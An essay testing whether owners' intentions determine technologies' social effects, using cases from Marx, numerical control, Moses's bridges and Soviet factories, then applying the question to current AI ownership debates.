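# Do the intentions of a technology's owners determine its effect on society? The argument, its limits and the case of AI

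## The claim and the terms it uses

The ownership view is the claim that a technology's effect on society depends mainly on the aims of those who own and direct it. People who hold this view attribute a technology's harms to greedy or reckless owners and its benefits to public-spirited ones. Much of the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) relies on the same idea. People who care which company or government builds the most capable systems usually assume that the effects on everyone else will reflect the builder's aims.

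Put that loosely, the view is hard to test. It becomes easier to test as four premises:

1. The owners have a settled aim for the technology.
2. They are able to act on that aim.
3. The technology does what they direct it to do.
4. Its effects on society follow mainly from that direction.

*Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) mentions in passing the question of whether the social network X boosts its owner's posts. If the owner of an imaginary network wants to move public opinion his way, any of the four premises could still fail. Premise 1 fails if he changes his mind every month. Premise 2 fails if advertisers, lenders or a court stop him. Premise 3 fails if his engineers write code that lifts his posts but also many posts he dislikes. Premise 4 fails if the code works perfectly but public opinion moves because of a recession. The conclusion needs all four premises, so showing that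 a company's founders sincerely mean well supports only premise 1.

### What "determine" means

The claim worth testing is that a technology would have affected society very differently if its owners had wanted something else, even though no owner's aim fixes every detail of the effect. The comparison is between aims that an owner could realistically have, starting from the same laws, rivals and state of knowledge. Saying that owners' aims "mainly" determine the effect adds the condition that changing the aim would change the effect more than changing the law or the number of rivals would.

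A match between an owner's aim and the result is therefore weak evidence that the aim determined the result. A railway owner may want cheap travel for everyone, and travel may become cheap, but an owner who wanted only money might have cut fares just as far to fill the seats. The word "realistically" limits which aims count. An owner who wanted to scrap the railway would get a different result, but would not remain its owner for long. If all the aims that an owner can have and still remain the owner lead to about the same result, the view is false in that case, even if the owner feels free to choose.

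An owner might determine whether a technology arrives at all, what form it takes, or who gains from it, and these are separate questions. The owner of a high-speed line may have no influence over whether the world gets fast trains, but a great deal over where the trains stop, and may decide almost alone whether passengers or shareholders keep the savings. People often argue past each other because one side points out that a rival would have built the technology anyway, while the other points out that the owner kept the proceeds. Both are right, but the first point is about whether the technology arrives and the second is about who gains from it.

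### Who counts as the owner

Ownership is legal title and a claim on profits. Control is the power to decide how a thing is designed and used, and premise 2 is about control. The economist Gardiner Means made a similar distinction for whole companies in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). For Means, owning an enterprise essentially means having interests in it, or grounds for expecting to benefit from it, while controlling it essentially means having powers over it. His example is a legal minor who owns a business while a guardian holds nearly all the power. His practical test for control of a corporation is who can actually choose the board of directors, though he allowed that a bank may sometimes dictate policy to a company deep in its debt.

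Henry Ford both owned and controlled the Ford Motor Company, since he and his family held all of its stock. In other large companies, ownership and control had separated. Some people kept control through legal arrangements. The Van Sweringen brothers stacked holding companies, each with a controlling stake in the next, and so controlled eight large railroads with assets of over two billion dollars on an investment of less than twenty million. Other companies had too many shareholders for any of them to have control. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 per cent of its stock, the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent, and no director held even 0.1 per cent. A small shareholder could ignore the annual vote or sign their vote over to a committee that the managers had picked. Means concluded that the managers could virtually dictate their own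 successors.

Berle and Means (1932) made this a general thesis in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They argued that investors in a modern corporation hand their wealth over to those in control and may become mere recipients of the return on capital. Later researchers disputed how well this described American business. Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed the historical literature in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and found a pattern that was far from uniform, but they still regard the separation of ownership and control as a fair reference point for US corporate governance.

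The distinction between ownership and control matters more to the ownership view than the numbers do. A pensioner with a few shares in a chip maker doesn't determine anything about its chips, so "owners" in the four premises has to mean the people in control, whether or not they hold the shares. Even Means's test is not quite enough, because it identifies the people with power over a company, while engineers lower down or people outside the company may decide how a technology works. Means noted that governments, customers and suppliers have some control.

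An intention is what an owner aims at. In this report, an interest is what the owner's position rewards, whatever the owner aims at. (Means used the word more narrowly, for a stake in the benefits.) A newspaper proprietor may intend to inform voters and still have an interest in printing whatever sells. One way to tell whether intention or interest explains what the paper prints is to imagine another proprietor in the same position. If the paper would change, intention mattered, but if a kinder or harsher proprietor would end up printing much the same paper, the position explains it.

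### Three versions of the view

In its most familiar form, the view treats technology as a tool that has good effects if its users are good. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* takes the American gun lobby's slogan, that guns don't kill people, people do, as the model of this attitude. In the philosopher David Morrow's precise formulation, set out by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a new technology can have bad consequences only if people have vicious preferences about its use, or if minimally decent people use it in ignorance.

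Morrow states the thesis in order to attack it. He argues that technology makes some actions easier, that decent people then take the easier option, and that the combined results can be terrible. One of his examples is industrial fishing gear. Each crew has reason to take a little more than its share, modern gear makes that easy, and the stock may collapse although no one wanted it to. The commentary that IEET published objects that a fisherman who understands all this deserves some blame. He may, but the causal point still holds because no one intended the collapse.

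The tool version also has a gap, because users and owners are often different people. Luciano Floridi asks in OEB's *On Good and Evil* (2023) which people do the harm, if people do it. He lists the designers, the distributors, those who profit, the users and those who allow the thing to be available. The tool version is a version of the ownership view only where the owner is also the user or can direct what users do.

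In the class-interest version, the owners' aims shape what a machine does to people, but those aims come from their position as owners, whatever their character. Replacing a harsh mill owner with a gentle one would therefore change little, while a different system of ownership might change a great deal. Marx is the usual reference for this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* notes that he did not condemn the steam engine or the spinning mill for the vices of bourgeois production.

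According to the good-steward version, careful people should own powerful technology because it will then do less harm. Anyone who argues that AI is safest in the hands of a conscientious company relies on this version. It requires more than the other two versions, because all four premises must hold and the owners' character must also outweigh their position. The class-interest version contradicts that last condition, so the two cannot both be right about the same company. Evidence that owners matter may support either version, so a reader has to check whether it concerns the owners' character or their position.

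### Value neutrality

Value neutrality is the thesis that artefacts carry no values and that good and bad lie only in their use. People easily mistake it for the ownership view, since the gun slogan seems to express both. Pitt (2014) gives the fullest defence in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*. As Miller reconstructs it in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, the argument is that if artefacts embodied values in any non-trivial sense, we could identify those values empirically from the artefacts, and that we cannot. Pitt asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He finds heights and depths on the drawings of a road bridge, and bricks and pavement in the bridge itself, but no values.

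Miller rejects both steps. He argues that an object can embody values without anyone noticing. High bars that divide a city bench into single seats, for example, work partly because passers-by do not realise that the bars keep homeless people from lying down. He also gives a sufficient condition for an artefact to embody a value: its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The last requirement is strict. Spikes would pass the test, but bars also help old people stand up, so a bench with bars may fail it even if the council's motive was bad.

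Heyndels agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks that Miller attacks the first step for bad reasons. A trained person may be able to identify a value that most people overlook. Heyndels thinks the mistake is to treat an artefact as a mere physical object. A list of a hammer's masses and lengths cannot show that it is a bad hammer, because that depends on what a hammer is for. Historians and sociologists identify the functions of things empirically all the time, and moral values can be read from functions. Because Pitt's thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, one clear counterexample refutes it, and Heyndels has several, including sea dikes, spiked benches and gas chambers. A stubborn defender could reply that a function lies in the makers' minds and records rather than in the object. That reply preserves the thesis as worded, but the thesis then implies very little about how things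 like spiked benches affect people.

One can hold the ownership view and still deny that technology is neutral. If a city puts spikes on its benches to keep homeless people off them, and the people go elsewhere, the benches are not neutral, and their owner's aim explains the effect. Building a value into an object is one way for an owner to get a result without supervising every user. Neutrality also doesn't imply the ownership view. A perfectly neutral hammer can be used for whatever the person holding it wants, and that person seldom owns the company that made it.

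However, rejecting neutrality creates some problems for the ownership view. Heyndels holds that an artefact's values can come from functions nobody intended, and cites a 2009 controversy over an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. Miller stresses that artefacts last, so the values in them can outlive the people who put them there. The aims that matter may then be those of a former owner.

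### Determinism and social construction

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel reduces it to the assumptions that technology follows its own laws, with little or no room for human choice, and that its impact on society is deterministic. He finds the idea in the work of Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger. Today he finds it mostly outside professional philosophy, both in hopeful talk of inevitable progress and in fears that machines will take over. A determinist has to reject premise 2 of the ownership view, because owners can't impose their aims through a technology that nobody can steer.

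Social construction is the opposite approach, which holds that technologies are human products, open to choice, and that people shape them according to their interests and values. In Wiebe Bijker's model, different social groups interpret the same artefact differently, and the interpretation that becomes dominant sets the path for later development. The ownership view is similar but narrower, because a constructionist may give users, regulators and engineers as much weight as the owner. Van de Poel prefers a position between determinism and construction, in which technology and society evolve together, some features of a technology become very hard to change, and new technologies have effects that no one expected. He concedes that it is hard to show that this position describes technology and society better than the other two.

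### Cause and blame

The ownership view is a claim about causes. Whether owners deserve praise or blame is a separate question, though people often infer the answer to one from the other, in both directions. IEET observes that neutrality appeals to inventors because it seems to clear them of responsibility for what their creations do. Floridi argues more harshly in the OEB essay that the people who decide which values go into a design usually prefer to hide that decision, and so they defend neutrality. Heyndels rejects neutrality but still holds human beings responsible. A designer who meant no harm may have been culpably ignorant, particularly if the product was new and many people were going to use it.

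The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a company sells a dangerous product that a rival would have brought out a week later. The company's aims made almost no difference to society, so by the counterfactual test they determined nothing. This is evidence against the ownership view, but it does not excuse the company, which still chose to sell the product. An owner can also determine an effect without being to blame for it. A railway owner's whim may decide which of two villages gets the station, and so which of them is a town a century later, but no one would blame him for the village that stayed small.

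## The argument that ownership decides what a technology does

### Marx on machinery

The class-interest version of the view goes back to Karl Marx. He begins the chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One* (1867) by quoting the economist John Stuart Mill, who doubted that all the mechanical inventions yet made had lightened anyone's daily work. Marx replies that capitalists install machinery to make goods cheaper and to get more unpaid work out of each day, not to lighten the work.

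He divides the working day into two parts. In the first, workers produce the equivalent of their wages, and in the second, they work for the owner without pay. If machinery makes the goods workers live on cheaper, and wages fall to match, the first part shrinks and the second grows. Suppose a twelve-hour day is split evenly. If cheaper goods cut the first part from six hours to four, the owner gains two hours of unpaid work a day without making the day longer.

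Marx also thought that machines would lengthen the working day. A machine is expensive and loses value as it wears out and as better models appear, so its owner wants to run it for as many hours a day as possible. This is why Marx held that machinery, which on its own shortens working hours, lengthens them when it is in the service of capital.

The explanation relies on the incentives of the owner's position and hardly at all on his character. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that he dealt with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories" and did not hold them responsible for the social relations that had made them what they were. In *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, he remarked that capitalists intend machinery to cut wages directly "only in isolated cases". A mill owner may only want to pay off his machines, but his workers may still end up working longer days.

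Working hours later fell in factories that capitalists still owned, which is a problem for this argument. In Britain, the Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills without changing who owned the mills or what machines were in them. Marx argued that owners made up for the lost hours by running the machines faster and giving each worker more of them to tend. He may be right about the owners, but he concedes that Parliament decided how long the day was. If a law can change a technology's effect this much while the owners' interests stay the same, it is hard to argue that the effect depends *mainly* on the owners.

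Marx also wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Taken literally, this reverses the argument, because it makes the owning class a product of the technology. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate on determinism to this remark. Both ideas could be true if steam-mills bring capitalists to power and the capitalists then decide how the mills affect the people who work in them. But in that case a revolution that kept the mills might soon produce a new set of masters, and Soviet factories are the natural place to check whether it did. According to Smith, historians who have studied where technologies come from mostly reject the literal reading and regard technologies as social products that a democracy could control.

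### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Marx was mainly concerned with how owners use existing machines. The historian David Noble argued that power also determines which machines get built. His *Social choice in machine design* (1979) compares two ways of automating machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. Skilled machinists had traditionally worked these with cranks and levers, judging the cut by touch, sound and sight. Workshops use the same tool for small batches of many different parts, so an automatic version had to remain versatile. Engineers therefore designed machines that took their instructions from a tape. They already knew from wartime work on aiming guns how to turn electrical signals into precise movements, but getting the instructions onto the tape was harder.

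General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed one method, called record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and playing the tape back produced identical parts. It needed no programmers, mathematics or computers. Noble maintains that it was accurate to within a thousandth of an inch, the same as its rival.

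The rival method, numerical control, makes the tape without the machinist. John Parsons, who manufactured helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and hired a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do most of the research. The laboratory demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Programmers turn the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the part, calculate the path of the cutting tool along up to five axes, and break that path into hundreds or thousands of instructions in a numerical code.

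Noble thinks that managers preferred numerical control largely because of who made the tape. Machinists who set a machine's speed can also hold back output, a practice called pacing that managers had been trying to stamp out since the nineteenth century. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. The company's engineers started their automation project soon afterwards and kept it secret. When they showed record-playback to potential customers, few were interested, and one asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". An engineer important to both projects told Noble that record-playback left speeds and output with the machinist, while numerical control gave them to management, and he saw no reason why management shouldn't have them. Noble collected much of this testimony long after the events, but people seldom state a motive so plainly, especially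 one that reflects badly on them.

The Air Force had other reasons for backing numerical control. It wanted parts for faster aircraft, quick changes of design, and tapes that would run in any contractor's plant, so that production could move if the enemy bombed one of them. It spent at least 62 million dollars on the technology between 1949 and 1959. Machine-tool builders were slow to respond, and up to 1953 only one, Giddings and Lewis, put in its own money. The builders took an interest after the Air Force agreed in 1955 to pay for over a hundred of the machines in its contractors' factories. The Air Force also pushed contractors to adopt a programming language called APT, which could handle five-axis work but required large computers and highly trained programmers. Aircraft companies could afford these on contracts that covered their costs plus a profit, but small workshops couldn't, and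 without APT they lost the chance of military work.

#### Technical need and cost

A simpler explanation is that numerical control could do things that record-playback could not. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, note that the first machines cut helicopter parts to a precision that even skilled operators could not readily reach. The German historian Thomas Wissert also traces the invention to complex aircraft parts in *Einführung der numerisch gesteuerten Werkzeugmaschinen in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023). Noble concedes that four- and five-axis work was beyond record-playback, and that numerical control promised bigger savings on labour and on the fixtures that hold and guide the work. He says he stresses control because other accounts leave it out, which is a fair reason to write about it but doesn't show that it mattered more than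 cost. Noble later expanded the essay into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984). Merritt Roe Smith praised its research but complained that it disregarded economic explanations of innovation, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*.

The best evidence for Noble's view comes from cases where keeping control of workers conflicted with cutting costs. He asked two managers in Connecticut why their operators could not write the simpler programs themselves. They gave two technical reasons, and after he answered both, one manager admitted that they did not want the operators to do it. Elsewhere, a company let machinists work without foremen or a punch clock, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Morale improved, and absenteeism and scrap fell, but the company ended the trial. It blamed the expense of extending the trial to other shops,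 while the union's agent thought the company was losing control of the workforce.

The Air Force would still have paid for numerical control even if the managers of the 1950s had trusted their machinists completely, because it needed parts that record-playback could not cut. Distrust of workers therefore explains little about why numerical control arrived, though it explains more about why record-playback vanished from simpler work, which it suited well. Gisholt had designed a version of record-playback for machinists to use on the shop floor, but Giddings and Lewis, by then a major maker of numerical controls, bought Gisholt and shelved the design.

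The Air Force did not own the aircraft companies or the machine-tool builders. It was a wealthy customer, and it influenced the design more than most of the owners did. Noble's history is therefore better evidence for the power of customers than for the power of owners. Developments abroad support this reading. Boustan and colleagues describe how Japanese makers, with government support, dropped the costly sensors in American machines and built cheaper, less precise ones for ordinary metalworking. By the early 1970s they dominated production. In West Germany, some makers relied on programming in the workshop from the later 1970s, which Wissert credits with making computerised control economical for small lathes and milling machines. So the technology could take several forms, and the American form suited an unusual customer.

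#### What happened on the shop floor

The machtools that managers chose did not give them the control they wanted. Noble reports that metal shifts when a clamp releases it, cutters wear down, and programs contain errors, so operators had to keep intervening. Many firms put unskilled workers on the new machines, found that crashes were expensive, and quickly went back to skilled ones. The machines had dials for overriding the programmed speed, and in some shops operators left them all at 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by writing programs that ran at 130 per cent. Others locked the dials, and the machines stopped producing good parts. In terms of the four premises, these managers had an aim and could act on it, but the machine did not do what they had chosen it for.

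Noble also compared two factories with similar products and the same types of computerised machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs. At the state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, the operators all learned programming and routinely changed the programs to suit themselves. Noble attributes the difference mainly to Kongsberg's strong local union, which had spent seven years studying the new computer systems and had its own official examine each one before it came in. A supporter of the ownership view might credit state ownership instead. But Noble adds that Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway, so the supporter would have to explain why other Norwegian factories differed from it.

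Other people in the trade doubted that numerical control had taken skill away from workers. In 1984 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die software company in Ann Arbor. He claimed that about 90 per cent of the machines were in small workshops, which had bought them for practical reasons and put experienced machinists in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that a 1983 survey had found 60 per cent of the machines in plants with more than a hundred employees. But Fallows was not persuaded either that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers, and he expected Kuttner's description to become more accurate as prices fell and small shops bought more machines.

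### Aims built into artefacts

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the design of a machine or a road can settle a dispute in advance. One of his examples comes from the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s, while fighting the moulders' union, Cyrus McCormick II spent about 500,000 dollars on pneumatic moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. Unskilled men could run the machines, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised the union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

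All four premises hold here, and the poor castings make the case convincing. If the machines had also been cheaper, nobody could tell whether McCormick had bought them to save money or to break the union. It is less clear whether the result depended on McCormick's character. Breaking a union may be profitable in the long run even if the castings are not, so another owner in his position might have done the same.

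Winner's most famous example is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, an official who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred of them, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Buses were twelve feet tall. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner argued that he built the overpasses low to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, away from places such as his park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. If Winner is right, the overpasses continued to have the discriminatory effect Moses intended long after he had lost his power.

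In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) re-examined the evidence and found it weak. Caro's account of the bridges rests on two conversations, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the motive. Koppelman spoke to Caro almost half a century after the event. People could also reach the beaches by many ordinary roads. The strongest objection is that American parkways routinely excluded buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles. Joerges knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers he wrote to also told him that higher bridges would have cost considerably more for no benefit.

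This undermines the counterfactual claim even if Moses was as prejudiced as Caro thought. A tolerant commissioner with the same budget and traffic rules would probably have built low bridges too, and the same people would have been excluded. Joerges accepts that Moses did worse things elsewhere, and his objection does not account for the railway veto, which was Moses's own decision. Caro took the veto as a sign of prejudice, but Joerges points out that it can be read differently. Moses himself wrote in a 1951 report that the 80-cent one-way fare deterred many people and sent low-income families to crowded Coney Island instead.

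Joerges leaves one part of Winner's argument intact. A low bridge makes exclusion last, whatever the reason for building it, because a city can repeal a ban on buses in an afternoon but has to rebuild two hundred bridges before the buses can run. In a later preface to *The Whale and the Reactor* (*A Baleia e o Reator* in Portuguese), Winner still defended the bridges as an example, but he added that they could prompt people to look for other political artefacts, whatever they thought of Moses's. That more modest defence is sensible, since the McCormick machines support his general claim better than the bridges do.

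#### The tomato harvester

Winner thought that an artefact could be political without anyone having planned its political effects. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts tomato plants from the ground and shakes off the fruit in a single pass. Plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the shaking. The machine saved five to seven dollars a ton over picking by hand, but it cost more than 50,000 dollars, so only very large growers could justify buying it. According to Winner, California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although they were producing substantially more tomatoes. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

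Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, specifically cleared the developers of any wish to concentrate the industry. Winner argues that agricultural research at public universities had favoured large businesses for decades, so the harvester benefited the people who usually gained from such research. A group of farmworkers and others sued the university for spending public money on projects that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting their argument would rule out all research with any practical use.

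The harvester does not fit easily with the good-steward version of the view. Its developers worked for a public institution and meant no harm to small farmers, yet most of the small farmers went out of business. The class-interest version fits better, because the growers who bought the machine had an interest in it whatever they felt about their neighbours. But this version is also incomplete, since those growers did not design the machine, and a university with different priorities might have worked on a small, cheap harvester instead. Winner remarks that even after a community accepts a machine, smaller choices about its design can shift power again. That happened here when people chose to add electronic sorters to the harvester, even if nobody intended the result.

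### The direction of innovation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson offer a more general theory in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that a society can usually develop a technology in several directions, and that it tends to follow the vision of people with enough power to get their ideas adopted. Much of that power is the ability to persuade others. After building the Suez Canal without locks, Ferdinand de Lesseps convinced investors that a canal across Panama could do without them too. His vision determined what kind of canal his company tried to dig, but more than 20,000 people died and the company collapsed in 1889 with the canal unfinished.

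Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity raises everybody's wages only if new technology gives employers a reason to want more workers and workers are strong enough to claim a share. They therefore reject the common assumption that it always does so eventually. On their account, neither condition held in the early decades of industrial Britain, and wages barely moved. Both conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, as new industries created new kinds of work and workers won unions and the vote. So the powerful can steer technology as they want only where others are too weak to resist. This makes the theory more plausible than the view that ownership alone decides, but also means two countries with equally selfish owners could end up with very different results.

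A critic can accept this history and still doubt that anyone can pick the right direction in advance. Numerical control is a good test, because many of its buyers hoped to do without skilled machinists. Boustan and colleagues studied how its computerised successor affected jobs in seven American metal industries. They had no yearly figures for each industry's machine purchases, so they estimated its exposure from the types of tool it had used in 1958 and how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exports of each type became computerised. In the more exposed industries, productivity and total employment both rose. Workers without a college education lost jobs, but graduates gained more jobs than those workers lost. Employment grew among union members and shrank among other workers.

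These results only partly support Acemoglu and Johnson. The difference between union and non-union workers is what one would expect if workers' strength affects who gains, although unionised plants may have differed in other ways. But someone in 1970 who sorted new machines into those that replace workers and those that help them would surely have put this one in the first group, and total employment rose anyway. Research reviewed by Boustan and colleagues suggests that robots, which came later, reduced employment in exposed American industries but not in Germany or Japan. A government that wanted to steer innovation towards workers' interests would have had trouble predicting either result from the machines alone.

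*Power and Progress* criticises the AI industry's ambition to match and replace human abilities and recommends "machine usefulness", meaning tools that make people better at their work. Acemoglu quantified part of the argument in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (*Economic Policy*, 2025). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and predicted that it would widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. He based the estimate on studies of much weaker systems than those of 2026, so the productivity figure may well be too low. A larger gain would still leave open the book's main question, which is who receives it.

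### The claim that AI's danger is its owners

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein in a 2021 interview that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". On this view, if a company replaces its staff with software, the staff should worry about the company's reasons for cutting costs. The argument is close to Marx's, and it is persuasive about redundancies. It applies less well to harms that a publicly owned system could cause just as easily, such as a fault that cuts off a city's electricity.

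Alberto Garzón, an economist and former Spanish minister, makes a stronger claim in *Have we lost control over AI?* (September 2026). He argues that talk of humanity losing control of AI distracts people from the minority who have always controlled it. He worries about workplace surveillance, lost jobs, and foreign companies that run a country's electricity grid, and he wants to limit the power of AI's owners.

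He has a reasonable case for premise 1, that the owners have a settled aim, if the aim is profit. Some executives also talk openly about politics. The New World's *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology* quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, saying that his technology weakens the economic power of humanities-trained voters, who are largely Democrats, and strengthens that of working-class men with vocational training. The essay presents this as a company building its politics into its products. That may be right, but any AI that does office work well would threaten the same voters, whatever its maker's politics. Karp's remark is good evidence that he would welcome this shift, but it does little to show that his wishes are the cause.

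On premise 2, Garzón asserts without argument that a minority is in control, and his own essay makes this doubtful. He thinks AI may be an immense bubble, which idle international capital has inflated without any clear gain in productivity. If so, the owners depend on investors they don't control, and may lose their companies if those investors lose confidence. He also calls for limits on the owners' power, but this would be futile if nobody else had any power. A small group can have far too much power over a technology and still not be free to use it however it likes.

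Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Garzón writes that AI has no consciousness and that "all its internal objectives are programmed in advance". But developers do not write a large model's objectives line by line. They train it on data and then adjust its behaviour, and they can't be sure in advance what they will get. Garzón partly admits this when he says that whoever deployed a system without controls is politically responsible even if it behaves in unforeseen ways. He may be right about who is to blame, but if a company could not steer its own system, neither it nor anyone else would be in control.

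If premise 3 fails for some effects, premise 4 fails for them too, because harm from unforeseen behaviour does not follow from the owners' direction. Premise 4 is more plausible for surveillance. An employer who buys software to monitor his staff usually succeeds in monitoring them, and another employer might not have bought it. But the employer makes that decision, and he rarely owns the company that built the model. Garzón's argument is therefore stronger for technology that works as intended than for the danger he is trying to explain away.

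A few days later, Rezgar Akrawi (2026) took up the theme in *Artificial Intelligence*, under the subtitle "Private Ownership, Collective Risks". Akrawi starts with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon accused the two largest companies in the field of "gambling with our lives", and said that the people building these systems earnestly believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about their beliefs, they are hardly building AI because they want that outcome. They must have another motive, such as money, fear of a rival or the conviction that they will be more careful than anyone else. Private ownership could explain the pursuit of money, but people at a government laboratory could easily have the other two motives.

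## Cases in which the owner changed and the technology stayed

Argument alone cannot settle whether a government laboratory would treat AI differently from a private company. Older technologies offer better evidence because some have changed hands. The test is whether a technology's effects on people change when its owner or the owner's aims change but the technology stays the same.

A change that follows a sale may not be the new owner's doing. The business may have been sold because it was already changing, as when a newspaper loses readers and its proprietor then sells. An election or a recession may also fall in the same months as the sale. The usual remedy for both problems is to compare the business with similar ones that kept their owners. Changes in staff and readership are harder to classify. If a new owner replaces the editors with people who agree with him, that counts as part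 of his effect, because it is how he gets his way. If readers leave in disgust, he has caused the change but did not direct it.

If a technology's effect stays the same under a new owner, the reason is ambiguous. The technology or the market may have left the new owner no choice, or the new owner may have wanted the same things as the old one. The comparison is evidence about the influence of owners' aims only if the two owners' aims differed.

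A change of owner probably alters some of a technology's effects more easily than others. An owner can change what a television station broadcasts, or who receives a factory's profits, without replacing the equipment. The organisation of work seems harder to change, because it depends partly on the machines.

### Soviet factories and American methods

Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, in *On Authority* (1872), expected factory discipline to survive any change of owner. He asked his anarchist opponents to suppose that a revolution had removed the capitalists and given the workers the land and the machinery. In a cotton mill, the cotton would still go through at least six successive operations, mostly in different rooms, and steam would still drive the machines. Everyone would have to start and stop at the same hours, and someone would have to settle questions about production and materials.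 Railways need the same discipline to prevent accidents, and a ship in danger needs even more. Engels concluded that large-scale industry imposes authority and subordination "independently of all social organisation", and that wanting to abolish authority in it amounted to wanting to abolish the industry.

Engels's examples support a narrower conclusion. A steam engine requires everyone in the mill to keep the same hours, but it does not require a twelve-hour day. In Engels's own account, the workers first agree on the hours, then settle other questions through a delegate or, if possible, by majority vote. His opponents told him that this was not authority, only a task that workers entrust to their delegates. He replied that they had changed only the name. But a foreman whom the workers can vote out is surely different from one whom the owner appoints. Some socialists also dislike the argument.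 The critic judgesabo objects in *Read On Authority* that socialism is supposed to free workers from domination by the machine, so it is odd for Engels to claim that industry is despotic by nature.

The Soviet Union provides a large but messy test. In the decades before the revolution, the American engineer Frederick W. Taylor had developed what he called scientific management, in which planners took decisions away from foremen, timed each movement of a job with a stopwatch, and gave workers detailed instructions. Fast workers earned bonuses and slow ones paid penalties. Lenin at first called this a "scientific system of sweating", according to a course page from Ohio State University. Once in power, he changed his mind, and in *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government*, which *Pravda* published in April 1918, he urged socialists to learn from capitalism's big organisers.

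*Part 2 of my review of American Genesis*, an essay on a book by the historian Thomas Hughes, describes what followed. Lenin thought Taylor's system combined capitalist brutality with real scientific achievement, and he wanted Russia to teach it, test it and adapt it. The Communist Party had Taylor's book translated and tried to extend his methods from single factories to the whole economy. The government imported American machinery and hired American firms, including Ford, to design and build large factories and hydroelectric dams. The American engineers who came to direct the construction ended up teaching peasants who arrived late because they had no clocks at home. Engels was right on at least this point, since socialist factories needed punctual workers as much as capitalist ones did.

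The owner's aims did change some things. Private shareholders no longer took the profits, and party officials set the targets. At the Magnitogorsk steelworks, officials insisted on starting the first blast furnace in January 1932, when it was three-quarters complete. An American engineer on the site recalled that officials had the furnace's great stacks built first because the stacks looked impressive in publicity pictures. Private steelmakers make foolish decisions too, but they have less reason to build for publicity. Senior officials might also label an honest mistake criminal sabotage, so engineers and managers became afraid to try anything new. In 1937 the purge reached Magnitogorsk, where the authorities arrested thousands of people, held them for months and exiled them.

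Much of the work stayed the same. Workers still performed standardised tasks under orders, and they still risked losing pay if they missed their quotas. To meet the quotas, they turned out shoddy goods and ran the new machines until the machines broke. The American labour leader Samuel Gompers had mocked Taylor for treating workers as machines, whereas the Soviet trade-union leader and poet Alexei Gastev wanted to deal with people "as with a screw, a nut, a machine". The review presents this as a sign that Russians embraced the idea, but Gastev's enthusiasm is poor evidence of what workers thought.

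This doesn't show that the machines left the Soviets no choice, even though it seems to confirm Engels. Lenin wanted Taylor's methods. He rejected capitalists' claim to the profits but, like them, wanted more output from each worker, so the change of owner hardly changed that aim. Better evidence for Engels would be a government that tried to let workers run such factories and found that the machinery made it impossible. Noble's account of the Kongsberg factory is evidence against Engels, since a strong union there helped operators gain control over their machines. If workers' influence over machines depends on such unions, it is important that a leading Soviet trade unionist sided with Taylor.

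### Electricity in Berlin, London and Chicago

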